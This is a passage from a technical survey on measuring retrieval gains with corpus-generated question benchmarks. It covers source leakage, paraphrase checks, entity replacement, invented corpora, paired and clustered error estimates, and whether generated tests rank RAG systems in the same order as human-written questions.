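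A paraphrasing model that sees the answer could cause the opposite problem by putting part of the answer into the question. The researchers saw no cases of this, but testing the rewritten questions without retrieval would help catch it.

The details that make a question easy to trace can also be needed to give it a single answer. If a paraphrase replaces "12 °C for nine days" with "a spell in the cold", another trial in the corpus may support a different answer, 18%. One way to check is to give the model the source chunk with each version of the question. If accuracy falls for the paraphrase, the rewording has made the question harder or ambiguous. If accuracy stays the same and only the score with search falls, the search is the more likely cause. This test wouldn't reveal the conflicting trial, because the model is given only the source chunk, so someone would still have to look for other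 defensible answers.

Some systems lose accuracy with any change in wording. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), human rewrites of benchmark questions lowered the accuracy of systems that decide when to search, in some cases by about as much as spelling errors did. The rewrites changed the systems' later searches, which then missed the necessary documents. A developer should therefore paraphrase independent questions too. If the gain falls as much on these as on the generated questions, general sensitivity to rewording could explain the drop without any dependence on the source's wording.

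#### What a paraphrase keeps

A model that paraphrases its own question may keep features of the source sentence besides its topic. For the lettuce question, it would probably still ask for a percentage, compare treated with untreated plants and list four numbers as options. These choices come from the paper's sentence, even if the paraphrase shares no words with it.

The model that paraphrases the questions may also have an advantage when it takes the test. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 outscored the researchers' own search system by 74 to 66 on questions about a catalog of geospatial data, after the questions were paraphrased. Claude had drafted the paraphrases, and the researchers warn that it may do better on questions in its own style. But GPT-5.5, which hadn't drafted them, scored 77, so the style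 can't explain all of the change.

Using a different model, as Venugopal and colleagues did, reduces this risk. But the question still tests the same fact, because the second model starts from a question that the first one wrote from the passage. A careful human editor would have the same problem.

Kucia and Gawlik's search system did better on generated questions than on questions they collected from students. This was true in six of the seven largest topics that both sets covered, so the mix of topics doesn't explain the gap. The exception was class schedules, where a couple of keywords were enough to find the main page and the generated questions were needlessly complicated. Adding BM25 to dense retrieval raised the share of sources found in the top five from 85% to 90% on the generated questions but lowered it from 55% to 53% on the students' questions.

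### Redpine's questions with the results hidden

Another approach is to limit what the question writer sees. Redpine, a Swedish company, sells AI systems access to more than 20 million scientific articles. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026) describes how the company made a set of 179 medical questions, published in October 2026.

Claude Opus 5 writes each question from one paper in Redpine's collection, with the paper's results hidden. It aims for a question of 10 to 22 words that a clinician might ask. The question must not hint at the study's design, thresholds or timing. One example is how frailty relates to stroke risk in patients with two particular heart conditions.

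The paper's specific findings go into the answer key, which lists two to four claims that a good free-text answer should make. For the lettuce paper, the question might be "How does cold treatment before planting affect slug damage to lettuce?" The 31%, the nine days and the 12 °C would appear only in the key.

#### Three test answers

Before experts see a question, Claude Sonnet 5 writes three test answers to it and grades how much of the key each one covers:

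| Information available for the answer | When the procedure flags the question |
|---|---|
| The source paper | Coverage below 75% |
| A different valid source | No minimum stated |
| No retrieved text | Coverage of 50% or more |

The answer without retrieval identifies questions that a model can answer from memory. The answer from another source is the most relevant to source leakage. If it covers much less of the key than the answer from the source paper, the key probably rewards details or phrasing found only in that paper. But Dorm and Vesterbacka don't set a minimum for the answer from another source or report the three answers' average scores. They say the 75% rule catches keys that reward one paper's phrasing, but an answer based on that paper should do well on such a key. The difference in coverage between the answers from the source paper and from another source would be a better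 test.

The other-source answer does help control later changes to the keys. Three experts reviewed 180 questions, dropped one, reworded 40 and changed the keys of 14. A new key couldn't lower the coverage of the other-source answer by more than 5 points or raise the coverage of the no-retrieval answer by more than 5. This limit keeps reviewers from making a key much more dependent on one paper, but it doesn't fix a key that was too dependent from the start.

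#### The gain over web search

Dorm and Vesterbacka then had Claude Opus 5 answer the questions with web search alone and with web search plus Redpine. Claude Sonnet 5 judged which claims the answers made.

| Questions | Web search | Web search plus Redpine | Gain, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 179 | 70.2% | 80.1% | 10.0 | 5.8 to 14.2 |
| 105 from open-access papers | 70.1% | 76.7% | 6.7 | 1.7 to 11.6 |
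| 74 from paywalled papers | 70.3% | 84.9% | 14.6 | 7.2 to 22.1 |

These gains are measured against web search, not closed-book answers, so they aren't comparable with most of the retrieval gains discussed so far. The larger gain on paywalled papers fits the idea that reading the source paper matters, because web search usually can't open those papers. But that idea might also lead us to expect worse web search results on the paywalled questions, and web search did equally well on both groups. The two intervals also overlap, so part of the difference could be chance.

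The company is testing its own product on questions drawn from its own corpus, so every question's source is in Redpine's collection, while web search may not be able to reach that source. The procedure also used Redpine's search to pick the papers, so that search had already found each source at least once. Hiding the results makes the wording of the questions more natural, but it doesn't remove either advantage.

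The company found a much smaller difference on 208 claims from SciFact, a public benchmark that Redpine didn't write. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 94.4% of the claims correctly with Redpine, 93.1% with web search and 87.6% without retrieval. Redpine's lead over web search was 1.3 points, but there was little room for a larger one, so the result doesn't show that the 10-point gain is inflated. Questions written in the same way from papers outside Redpine's collection would more fairly test how useful the product is for new questions. Removing the 179 source papers from the collection would show how much of the gain depends on them.

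### Replacing the names

Other benchmark developers change the questions and documents together. Liu and colleagues measured how often GPT-5 could answer retrieval benchmark questions from memory, and built SeedRG to prevent such answers. It takes an existing question, its answer and its supporting text, and replaces the people, places and other entities with new ones of the same type. In one example, a reggae band became "Mellow Vibes Harmony". SeedRG rejects the new question if a model gets it right in any of three attempts without documents.

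It makes the same substitutions in the question *q*, the answer *a* and the supporting text *c*. If *M* is the list of substitutions, then:

*q*′ = *M*(*q*), *a*′ = *M*(*a*), *c*′ = *M*(*c*)

The question therefore still shares the same names with its source after the change. If "lettuce" becomes "dorrel" and "slugs" become "vims", the question and the paper both mention dorrel and vims. The source may even become easier to find, because BM25 gives almost its highest possible weight to an invented name that appears in only one of 100,000 chunks.

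The table shows how GPT-5's scores on three benchmarks changed when Liu and colleagues replaced the names. The retrieval columns use ordinary dense retrieval.

| Benchmark | Original, closed-book | Original, retrieval | Original gain | New names, closed-book | New names, retrieval | New gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0 | 83.8 | 33.8 | 1.4 | 44.6 | 43.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 62.9 | 87.1 | 24.2 | 11.4 | 51.4 | 40.0 |
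| QASC | 75.0 | 91.0 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 87.0 | 73.0 |

As Liu and colleagues intended, SeedRG produced new questions that GPT-5 could rarely answer from memory. Because the model knew fewer of the answers, the retrieval gain rose on all three benchmarks and more than quadrupled on QASC. The search had not become more useful for questions from other writers.

Finding the source wasn't much of an obstacle either. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the supporting documents for the new questions, it scored 43.2% on HotpotQA, 57.1% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 85.0% on QASC. Dense retrieval did slightly better on two of the three. These small differences don't mean much with only 70 to 100 questions per benchmark, but a test like this can show a large gain from retrieval even when the source documents are easy to find.

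Asking a model to invent questions and supporting text from scratch was less effective at preventing models from answering from memory. GPT-5 still answered 19% to 39% of those questions without documents, because many were about real films, bands or people.

### Inventing the corpus

Developers can avoid real-world knowledge by inventing every document. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that creates a fictional population with families, friends, jobs and hobbies, and writes a short article about each person. The program can make a new world for every test, and takes about six minutes to generate one with 100,000 people. It doesn't use a language model because Llama 3.3 70B made factual errors in the team's trials.

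The program fills in templates for both articles and questions. An article might contain "The hobby of David is birdwatching", and a question might be "Who is the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" These questions share their most distinctive words with their source by design, so they have the same problem as the lettuce item.

Multi-step questions make it harder to retrieve the needed facts by word matching alone, although all of those facts are still in the index. To answer "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?", a system has to find David's article, read the friend's name and then search for the friend, because the question's wording leads only to David's article. Systems that searched once could answer only single-step questions, and scored near zero on questions with five or more steps. In a world of 5,000 people, GPT-4o's F1 score was 10.1 with one search and 36.9 when it could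 search repeatedly.

Gong and colleagues expect new worlds to resist training contamination, but leave a test of this to future work. *Construction of a Japanese RAG Benchmark Using Synthetic Documents* (Li, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) uses documents that a language model wrote about people, organizations or events that don't exist. Language models and people then created the questions and answers together. An invented corpus suits the paper's aim, which is to measure how well models answer from retrieved documents without help from training data.

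A benchmark about an invented world can't show how much search would help on an independent exam, because nobody outside the project knows about that world. Any question about it has to come from the documents or from the facts behind them.

Writing questions from the stored facts is one way to control their wording. PhantomWiki stores David's hobby separately from the article, so one writer could use that record to write an article and another could use it to write a question, without either seeing the other's text. Comparing the gain on those questions with the gain on questions written from the articles would isolate the effect of borrowed wording, and the model could not have known the answers beforehand.

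## How large must the gap between two gains be to count as evidence?

Comparing a generated benchmark with an independent exam comes down to one subtraction:

Gap = retrieval gain on generated questions − retrieval gain on independent questions

Source leakage would produce a positive gap. So could luck, or any of several ordinary differences between the two tests.

In the Argonne study, Qwen-1.5-14B gained 7.7 points from chunks on the generated questions and 2.7 on the exam, so the gap is 5.0. But 2.7 points on a 335-question exam is only nine questions, and the gain might have been zero or twice as large on another 335 questions of the same kind.

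### Counting the answers that changed

The model answers every question twice, once with retrieval and once without. If it is right both times or wrong both times, the question adds nothing to the gain. Suppose retrieval fixes *f* answers out of *n* and breaks *b* that were right before. Then:

Gain: *g* = (*f* − *b*) / *n*

Share of answers changed: *c* = (*f* + *b*) / *n*

Standard error of the gain = √((*c* − *g*²) / *n*)

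The standard error is the typical distance between the measured gain and the gain on an endless supply of similar questions. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval. Because the generated questions and the exam questions are separate samples, their errors combine like this:

Standard error of the gap = √(SE² for generated questions + SE² for exam questions)

Gokdemir and colleagues don't report how many answers changed. If a fifth did, 67 exam answers would have changed, 38 from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong. The margin of error would then be ±4.8 points for the exam gain and ±0.7 for the gain on the 16,680 generated questions. The gap between the two gains would be 5.0 ± 4.8 points, or anywhere from 0.2 to 9.8.

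Ignoring the pairing and treating the two exam scores as coming from different sets of questions would give ±7.5 for the exam gain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation whenever two sets of answers are to the same questions, since it requires nothing extra.

The result depends heavily on the assumed fifth:

| Share of answers changed | Margin on the gap | 95% interval |
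|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±3.4 | 1.6 to 8.4 |
| 15% | ±4.2 | 0.8 to 9.2 |
| 20% | ±4.8 | 0.2 to 9.8 |
| 25% | ±5.4 | −0.4 to 10.4 |

A fifth is plausible but may be slightly low. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested two small models on 1,273 medical exam questions. Retrieval fixed 156 of Gemma 3 4B's answers and broke 145, so 24% changed for a net gain of 0.9 points. For MedGemma, a version trained on medical text, it fixed 124 and broke 148, so 21% changed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many pairs of models and offers the rule of thumb that the variance of the paired difference is close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy. For Qwen on the exam, that gives about 25%. The gap is just distinguishable from zero at 20% but not at 25%.

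If the two counts were published, readers would not have to guess them. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of how the order of options affects models, reports how many answers each method fixed and broke, and applies an exact test to those counts. An exact test is also safer for small sets such as the 189 exam questions without mathematics. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual normal approximation tends to give margins that are too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

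The gap between two gains needs its own test, because one gain can be statistically significant and the other not, without the two differing reliably from each other. Gelman (2005) makes this point in *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*. Qwen's gain on the generated questions is far above zero, while its exam gain, at −2.1 to 7.5, could be zero, but this doesn't establish that retrieval works on one test and fails on the other. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an example with *p*-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Only the first looks like strong evidence, but if they come from two identical experiments, the results differ by only about 1.1 standard errors.

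### How many exam questions would be enough?

Generating more questions would narrow the margin of error on Qwen's gap by at most about 0.05 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the exam.

A common target is an 80% chance of detecting a true gap with a 95% interval. This requires the gap to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Adapting Miller's sample-size formula to two sets of questions, and leaving out the small *g*² term, gives:

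Exam questions needed ≈ *c* / ((gap / 2.8)² − SE² for generated questions)

The gap and the standard error are proportions here, so 5 points is 0.05.

| True gap | Questions needed if 20% of answers change | If 25% change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 160 | 200 |
| 5 points | 650 | 820 |
| 3 points | 1,950 | 2,500 |
| 2 points | 5,100 | 6,900 |

With 335 questions, a study would detect a true gap of 5 points only about half the time. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a similar borderline case, in which two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. One standard test gave *p* = 0.049 and an exact test gave *p* = 0.054. The benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect a difference of that size reliably.

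The questions may already exist in ASTRO's study guides. Its board certification page lists editions from 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2023, and a 2026 edition has since appeared. Two editions the size of the 2023 guide would provide about 650 questions if they don't repeat each other. The 2026 edition is also newer than all eight models, so any new questions in it can't have been in their training data.

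Asking each question several times and averaging the results can also help, because it removes part of the noise from answers that change between runs by chance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that averaging lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 8 points to between 2 and 4. The benefit is smaller when answers vary less. The answers from each of Buskila's models matched at least 99% of the time across three runs, so more repetition would have added almost nothing.

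All of this assumes that the goal is to learn about questions beyond those on the test. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call accuracy on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across a wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy." If only these 335 questions mattered, the choice of questions would add no sampling error, but claims about leakage are almost always about the wider population.

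### Questions from the same document

The formulas so far treat every question as independent. Suppose a benchmark has ten questions about the paper on lettuce and slugs. Search will probably fail on all ten if the software garbled the paper's text, and it may help with most of them if the paper is clearly written. Ten questions from ten different papers would give a developer more evidence.

Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. Let *d* be +1 for a fixed answer, −1 for a broken one and 0 for an unchanged one. For each document, add up *d* − *g* over its questions to get a total *S*. Then:

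Clustered standard error = √(sum of *S*² over all documents) / *n*

When answers to questions from the same document tend to change in the same direction, the total changes for each document are large, and so is the clustered standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times as large as the ordinary one.

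For planning, it is easier to use the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of questions per document and ρ is the correlation between questions from the same document. With 2,000 questions from 50 papers and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 4.9, so the benchmark is about as informative as 410 independent questions.

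Even very small correlations within groups matter when the groups are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro by subject, about 859 per group. For one pair of models 6.6 points apart, the correlation was 0.036. Detecting that difference takes 432 questions under the ordinary formula but 13,621 under the clustered one, which is more than the test has.

#### Resampling whole documents

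A developer can get the same correction by resampling, which also works for more complicated statistics:

1. Draw documents at random with replacement, as many as the benchmark has, and keep all the questions from each.
2. Calculate the gain on the generated questions.
3. Draw exam questions the same way, keeping each question's two answers together, and calculate the exam gain.
4. Subtract, and repeat 10,000 times.

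The interval is the middle 95% of the results. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) does this with 24 source tables, keeping everything derived from a table together. The Argonne group could do the same, since each question's record includes the path of its source file.

Resampling is unreliable with very few sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested it on mathematics problems made from templates. When 100 problems came from only ten templates, intervals meant to include the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time. With 40 programming tasks from two code repositories, they did so 53% of the time. Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from earlier results on other sources and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. Adding sources is better still. Scores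 on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points with ten templates and 2.7 with 100.

Clustering by document barely matters for Qwen. The Argonne benchmark has fewer questions than its corpus has documents, and even a design effect of 2 would widen the margin of error on the gap by less than 0.1 points.

The exam is more of a concern. Its 32 topics have about ten questions each, and a correlation of only 0.05 within topics would widen its margin to ±5.8 points, enough for the gap's interval to include zero. Whether to make this correction depends on how much the mix of topics would change in a new exam. In another of Qiu's experiments, ordinary 95% intervals were right 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied from test to test, but 99% of the time when it stayed fixed. The study guide follows the certifying board's list of topics, so a new edition would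 probably keep a similar mix. The ordinary margin is therefore defensible, though not for a claim about other topics.

### Eight models, one exam

All eight models gained less from chunks on the exam than on the generated questions. If the eight results were independent, this would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But the models answered the same 335 questions, so an exam that happened to suit the corpus badly would lower all eight gains together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends analyzing all the models jointly, with the questions as a shared source of variation.

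Excluding the three models with signs of format or length problems (SmolLM3, TinyLlama and OLMo), the average gap is 3.5 points. If a fifth of each model's answers changed, and the changes were unrelated across models, the margin would be about ±2.2 points, which is smaller than the gap. If retrieval changed the same fifth of answers in the same way for every model, the margin would be ±4.8 points, which is larger than the gap. The published averages are not enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

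Singling out one model from eight also requires a stricter threshold. The strictest common adjustment, Bonferroni's, would require the gap to be 2.7 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and Qwen's gap is 2.0 standard errors from zero.

### Headroom

Qwen started at 77.6% on the generated questions, so it could gain at most 22.4 points. On the exam it could have gained 44. One way to adjust for this is to divide each gain by the errors that were left to fix:

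Share of errors removed = gain / (100 − closed-book accuracy)

| Model | Raw gap, in points | Errors removed, generated | Errors removed, exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.5 | 36% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 39% | 9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.5 | 20% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1 | 45% | 17% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 5.0 | 34% | 6% |

On this scale, the difference for Qwen is 28 points, with a margin of about ±11 if a fifth of the answers changed. The whole range is well above zero, whereas in raw points it was only barely above zero.

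Both the raw gain and the gain divided by the remaining errors depend on assumptions. Dividing by the remaining errors makes sense if retrieval could correct every error equally easily. But some generated questions may have wrong answers marked as correct, which accurate retrieval wouldn't fix, and some exam questions may ask for facts that the corpus doesn't contain. It is better to report both measures, and the conclusion is more credible when they agree.

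### Guessing and answer format

Retrieval teaches a model to answer some questions that it would have guessed correctly anyway. The usual correction for this divides the gain by 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of options. If we treat every exam question as having five options, Qwen's gains become 9.0 and 3.4 points. The gap between them grows to 5.6 points, but its margin of error also grows, to ±6.0. The share of errors removed needs no such correction, because the same factor appears in its numerator and denominator and cancels.

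The correction assumes that the model always chooses an option, but TinyLlama apparently didn't. A model that guessed at random but gave a usable answer only 45% of the time would get TinyLlama's exam score of 8.9%. If adding text to the prompt only made the model name a letter every time, its score would rise by about 11 points without any knowledge of radiation biology. That could account for most of TinyLlama's 17.4-point gain from chunks.

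To check for this, developers should report the share of unusable answers in each condition. Buskila reports shares below 0.5% in every condition, so format can't explain much there. Where the share is high, developers can measure the effect of format by running the model with irrelevant text. They can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, which gives an answer even when the model would have written something other than a letter.

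### Reporting the best of several results

The Argonne group reports only each model's best exam score across the three trace styles. The highest of three noisy scores tends to be too high, even if the styles are equally good.

For three equal styles with independent errors, the expected excess is 0.85 times the standard deviation of those errors. If two styles lead to different results on 10% to 20% of the questions, the best score would be about 1.0 to 1.5 points too high on average on the 335-question exam, compared with 0.15 to 0.2 points on the generated questions. This inflates the exam gain more, so the gap between the two trace gains looks smaller than it is. That makes leakage harder to detect, so it can't explain why seven of the eight models gained less from traces on the exam.

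A developer can avoid the problem by using the generated questions to choose the style, then reporting that style's exam score even if another style scored higher. A developer with no separate data can choose the style on one half of the exam and score it on the other, but that doubles the variance of the result.

### Different mixes of questions

Qwen gained about 6 points on the 146 exam questions that need mathematics and nothing on the other 189. The generated benchmark probably has far fewer mathematics questions, although nobody has published a count.

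Reweighting gives each type of exam question the weight it has in the generated benchmark:

Adjusted exam gain = sum over types of (share of generated questions × exam gain for that type)

If 5% of the generated questions needed mathematics, Qwen's adjusted exam gain would be 0.05 × 6.2 + 0.95 × 0, or 0.3 points. The gap would grow from 5.0 to 7.4 points, but its margin of error would be about ±6 points because 95% of the weight would fall on 189 questions.

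A stricter method is matching, in which a developer pairs each exam question with a generated question of the same topic, type and difficulty, and discards any without a match. This can leave few questions. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark of what models know, compared questions at high and low risk of training contamination. Matching them on three characteristics left only ten in each group. Matching on fewer characteristics left up to 105 per group, but also let differences between the groups back in.

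Difficulty is hard to match because it depends on the model. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024), a method for detecting training contamination, handles this with reference models. It fits a curve to their scores on two tests, then uses the curve to predict another model's score on one test from its score on the other. In the paper's illustration, 60% on the reference test predicts 37% on the original, so a measured 72% is suspicious. Someone studying source leakage could fit a curve to retrieval gains in the same way. The reference systems would need an index that lacks the source documents, since otherwise the predicted gains would already include the effect of leakage.

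### What a gap can't show without a baseline

Even a large, precise and well-matched gap may have nothing to do with leakage. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared models' accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases, expecting models that had memorized the originals to do worse on the paraphrases. But on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models that had not been deliberately contaminated also did about 21 points worse, because paraphrasing had made the questions harder.

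Xiao and Cheng solved this by subtracting the difference for an uncontaminated model. The corrected difference still averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions. It was 6.2 points for models that had seen the questions only once, and −1.2 for two models trained on legitimate practice material. These results are much stronger evidence than the raw difference because they are measured against a clean baseline, the control shows no effect, and the effect grows with exposure to the test questions.

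Source leakage allows the same kind of test, because a developer can control the dose by deleting source documents. The main explanations for a gap predict different results:

| Change | If the gap comes from the sources | If the exam is harder or outside the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sources of the generated questions | Gain falls on generated questions, not on the exam | Neither gain changes much |
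| Delete half of the sources, chosen at random | Gain falls about half as far | Neither gain changes much |
| Delete as many other documents at random | Neither gain changes much | Neither gain changes much |
| Write new questions the same way from documents outside the index | Gain is much smaller than on the original questions | Gain is about the same |

In the invented example with a 32-point gain, 20 of those points depended on the source documents. Deleting half of the documents should therefore reduce the gain to about 22 points, and deleting all of them should reduce it to about 12. This drop would link the gain to the documents, though not necessarily to their wording.

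These deletion tests are also far more precise than a comparison with an exam, because they use the same generated questions with and without the sources. If deleting the sources changed a fifth of Qwen's answers, a test on 16,680 questions would measure the effect to within about 0.7 points, compared with 4.8 points for the gap between the two gains.

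## Can a benchmark made from the corpus still rank systems correctly?

A developer choosing between several RAG systems may only need to know which is best, not exactly how accurate each one is. Questions written from the corpus could be good enough for that. If they add 20 points to every system's score, the best system still comes first. There is a precedent in image recognition, where models scored lower on a rebuilt ImageNet test but kept their order.

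Inflation reverses two systems only if it favors the worse one by more than the true difference between them:

Lead on generated questions = lead on independent questions + difference in inflation

Copied wording helps BM25 more than dense retrieval, so it can inflate their scores by different amounts. Researchers can check whether this changes the ranking by testing the same systems on both kinds of question. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) uses this check to validate generated search queries, on the premise that good substitutes for real queries should rank systems in a similar order.

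### Kendall's tau

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. Suppose four systems get these invented scores:

| System | Independent questions | Generated questions | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (dense retrieval) | 62% | 81% | 19 |
| B (BM25) | 58% | 84% | 26 |
| C (dense retrieval, smaller model) | 55% | 76% | 21 |
| D (dense retrieval, smallest model) | 47% | 70% | 23 |

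Four systems form six pairs. The two tests agree on five of them and disagree about A and B.

Tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. With only four systems, a high value can easily be luck. Four of the 24 possible orders give a tau of at least 0.67, so two unrelated tests would reach that value by chance one time in six.

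Tau also weights all pairs equally. If the tests had disagreed about C and D instead, tau would still be 0.67, but a developer picking the top-ranked system would still choose the best one. Here, the developer would pick B, which scores 4 points lower than A on independent questions. It helps to report that difference alongside tau.

Some studies use Spearman's correlation instead. It also runs from −1 to 1, but it depends on how far each system moves in the ranking.

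### Search settings and models

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, ranked RAG systems on human and generated questions from four datasets. Two were the public datasets SQuAD and ASQA, the latter made up of ambiguous questions about Wikipedia. The other two contained questions that users had asked internal chatbots at the software company Pegasystems. Each dataset supplied 94 to 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote another 100 from each dataset's documents. The systems answered in free text.

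In the first experiment, the model stayed the same and the search settings changed. The system retrieved up to one, five or ten chunks that were similar enough to the question, or the top ten regardless of similarity.

| Measure | What it compares | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word sequences shared with a reference answer | 0.84 |
| ROUGE | Wording shared with a reference answer, with more weight on completeness | 0.67 |
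| Semantic similarity | Meaning of the answer and the reference | 0.67 |
| Context precision | Whether relevant chunks rank near the top | 0.08 |

Comparing four settings with each other on each of four datasets gives 24 pairs. A mean tau of 0.84 means that roughly two pairs were in the opposite order, while a mean tau of 0.08 means that about 11 were.

The high values are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the settings differed mainly in how much text the model received, and more text usually improved the answers to both kinds of question. All four settings used the same dense retriever, so the experiment can't show whether generated questions would rank BM25 and dense retrieval correctly.

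The disagreement on context precision might lead a developer who looks only at the generated questions to retrieve too few chunks. Context precision was high for every setting on those questions because the best chunk usually came first and was enough to answer the question. On most of the human sets, however, retrieving only one chunk was clearly worse.

In the second experiment, Van Elburg and colleagues kept the search the same and compared five models, or four on the sales questions. The rankings often differed, and some values of tau were negative. The researchers suggest that the vaguer human questions allow a wider range of answers, so differences in the models' styles matter more. GPT-4o, one of the models compared, may also have had an advantage on questions it wrote.

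For the two company datasets, a chatbot wrote the human benchmark's reference answers and an expert edited them, which could favor models with a similar style. But two measures that don't use a reference answer also disagreed, so the wording of the references can't fully explain the disagreement.

With about 100 questions per test, two similar models can also swap ranks by chance. Splitting the human-written questions in half and ranking the models on each half would show how much disagreement to expect even when people wrote both tests. Because they compared so few systems, van Elburg and colleagues didn't test whether any of the agreement was statistically significant.

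### The Argonne models on both tests

Multiple-choice questions largely remove the problem of answer style. The Argonne group published scores for the same eight models on its generated questions and on the radiation oncology exam, which is enough to compare the two rankings across all 28 pairs of models.

| Text supplied to the models | Pairs in opposite order | Tau | Tau without SmolLM3 | Exam points lost by picking the generated test's winner |
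|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.0 |
| Chunks | 6 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| Best traces | 10 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 8.6 |

The two tests rank the models almost identically without retrieval, but they agree less when the models are given chunks and less still when they are given traces. Source leakage could cause this by helping some models more than others. However, SmolLM3 accounts for the whole drop in agreement with chunks, and its large gains may have more to do with the format of its answers than with leakage. Llama-3-8B's collapse on the mathematical exam questions accounts for much of the remaining drop with traces.

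Models are also harder to tell apart when they all score high. The six best models on the generated questions scored between 47.1% and 83.0% without retrieval, but between 85.6% and 91.6% with traces.

The generated questions were a better guide to what to put in the index. Every model did best on them with traces, then with chunks, and worst with no retrieval. Five of the eight models showed the same order on the exam. This fits van Elburg and colleagues' finding that generated questions are better for comparing search settings than for comparing models, although eight models and one exam are limited evidence.

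### A slower search with no clear benefit

Kucia and Gawlik's test of a university chatbot shows that even a choice between search settings can go wrong. The table gives the share of questions for which the right source was in the top five results, counting only the 165 student questions that had a fixed source page.

| Search method | 1,851 generated questions | 165 student questions | Seconds per query |
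|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval (ChromaDB) | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Dense retrieval (Qdrant) | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Dense retrieval plus BM25 (Qdrant) | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

A developer using the generated questions would choose the third method. But on the students' questions, that method found no more sources in the top five than the first method and took eight times as long.

Kucia and Gawlik write that the ranking "inverts", which slightly overstates the result. The difference between 54.5% and 52.7% is only three questions, and the third method put the right source first slightly more often than the second. If adding BM25 changed the result for a tenth of the student questions, the 95% interval for its effect would run from about −6.6 to 3.0 points. A small benefit is possible, but the 4.7-point lead on the generated questions did not appear on the student questions.

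The smaller number of student questions doesn't explain the lower scores. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random sets of 165 generated questions, and the third method scored at least 82.4% on every set.

The two tests also weighted pages very differently. The academic calendar was the source for 25.3% of the student questions that had a source, whereas no page was the source for more than 5.5% of the generated questions. A method that handles the calendar badly but finds obscure pages could rank first on the generated test and still serve a large share of students poorly.

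The other 157 student questions had no fixed source page. Some needed live information or personal details, and others were too vague. A good system should sometimes refuse these questions, ask for clarification or refer the student to a person. The generated questions all had a source page, so they can't rank systems on how well they handle such questions.

Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before choosing a search method. That is enough to see whether the generated questions are much longer than the real ones or cover the wrong topics, but too few to detect small differences in accuracy.

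### Ranking models that don't search

Some of the highest agreement comes from tests in which the models had no search system. In *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) present a program that generates tests from any set of documents. They used it to recreate seven MMLU subjects, including astronomy and anatomy, from a few Wikipedia pages each, for a total cost of under $15.

The generated multiple-choice questions were harder than the originals, but the models ranked in exactly the same order by average score. The paper mentions eight models but only seven data points in this comparison. Even with seven, two unrelated tests would produce identical rankings only once in 5,040 times.

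Agreement was much weaker for individual subjects, with a rank correlation of only 0.30 across 56 combinations of model and subject. Changes in difficulty could lower this correlation even if the models kept the same order within every subject. This would happen if, for example, the new astronomy questions were much harder than the originals and the new anatomy questions weren't. A developer interested in one field would need the correlation within that subject.

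Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had various models write multiple-choice questions about 100 passages from each of six datasets. They compared scores on these questions with scores on human-written questions about the same passages, and found that agreement between the two depends heavily on which model writes the questions.

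| Question writer | Rank correlation, average scores | Accuracy correlation, each model and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Five models together | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.97 | 0.79 |
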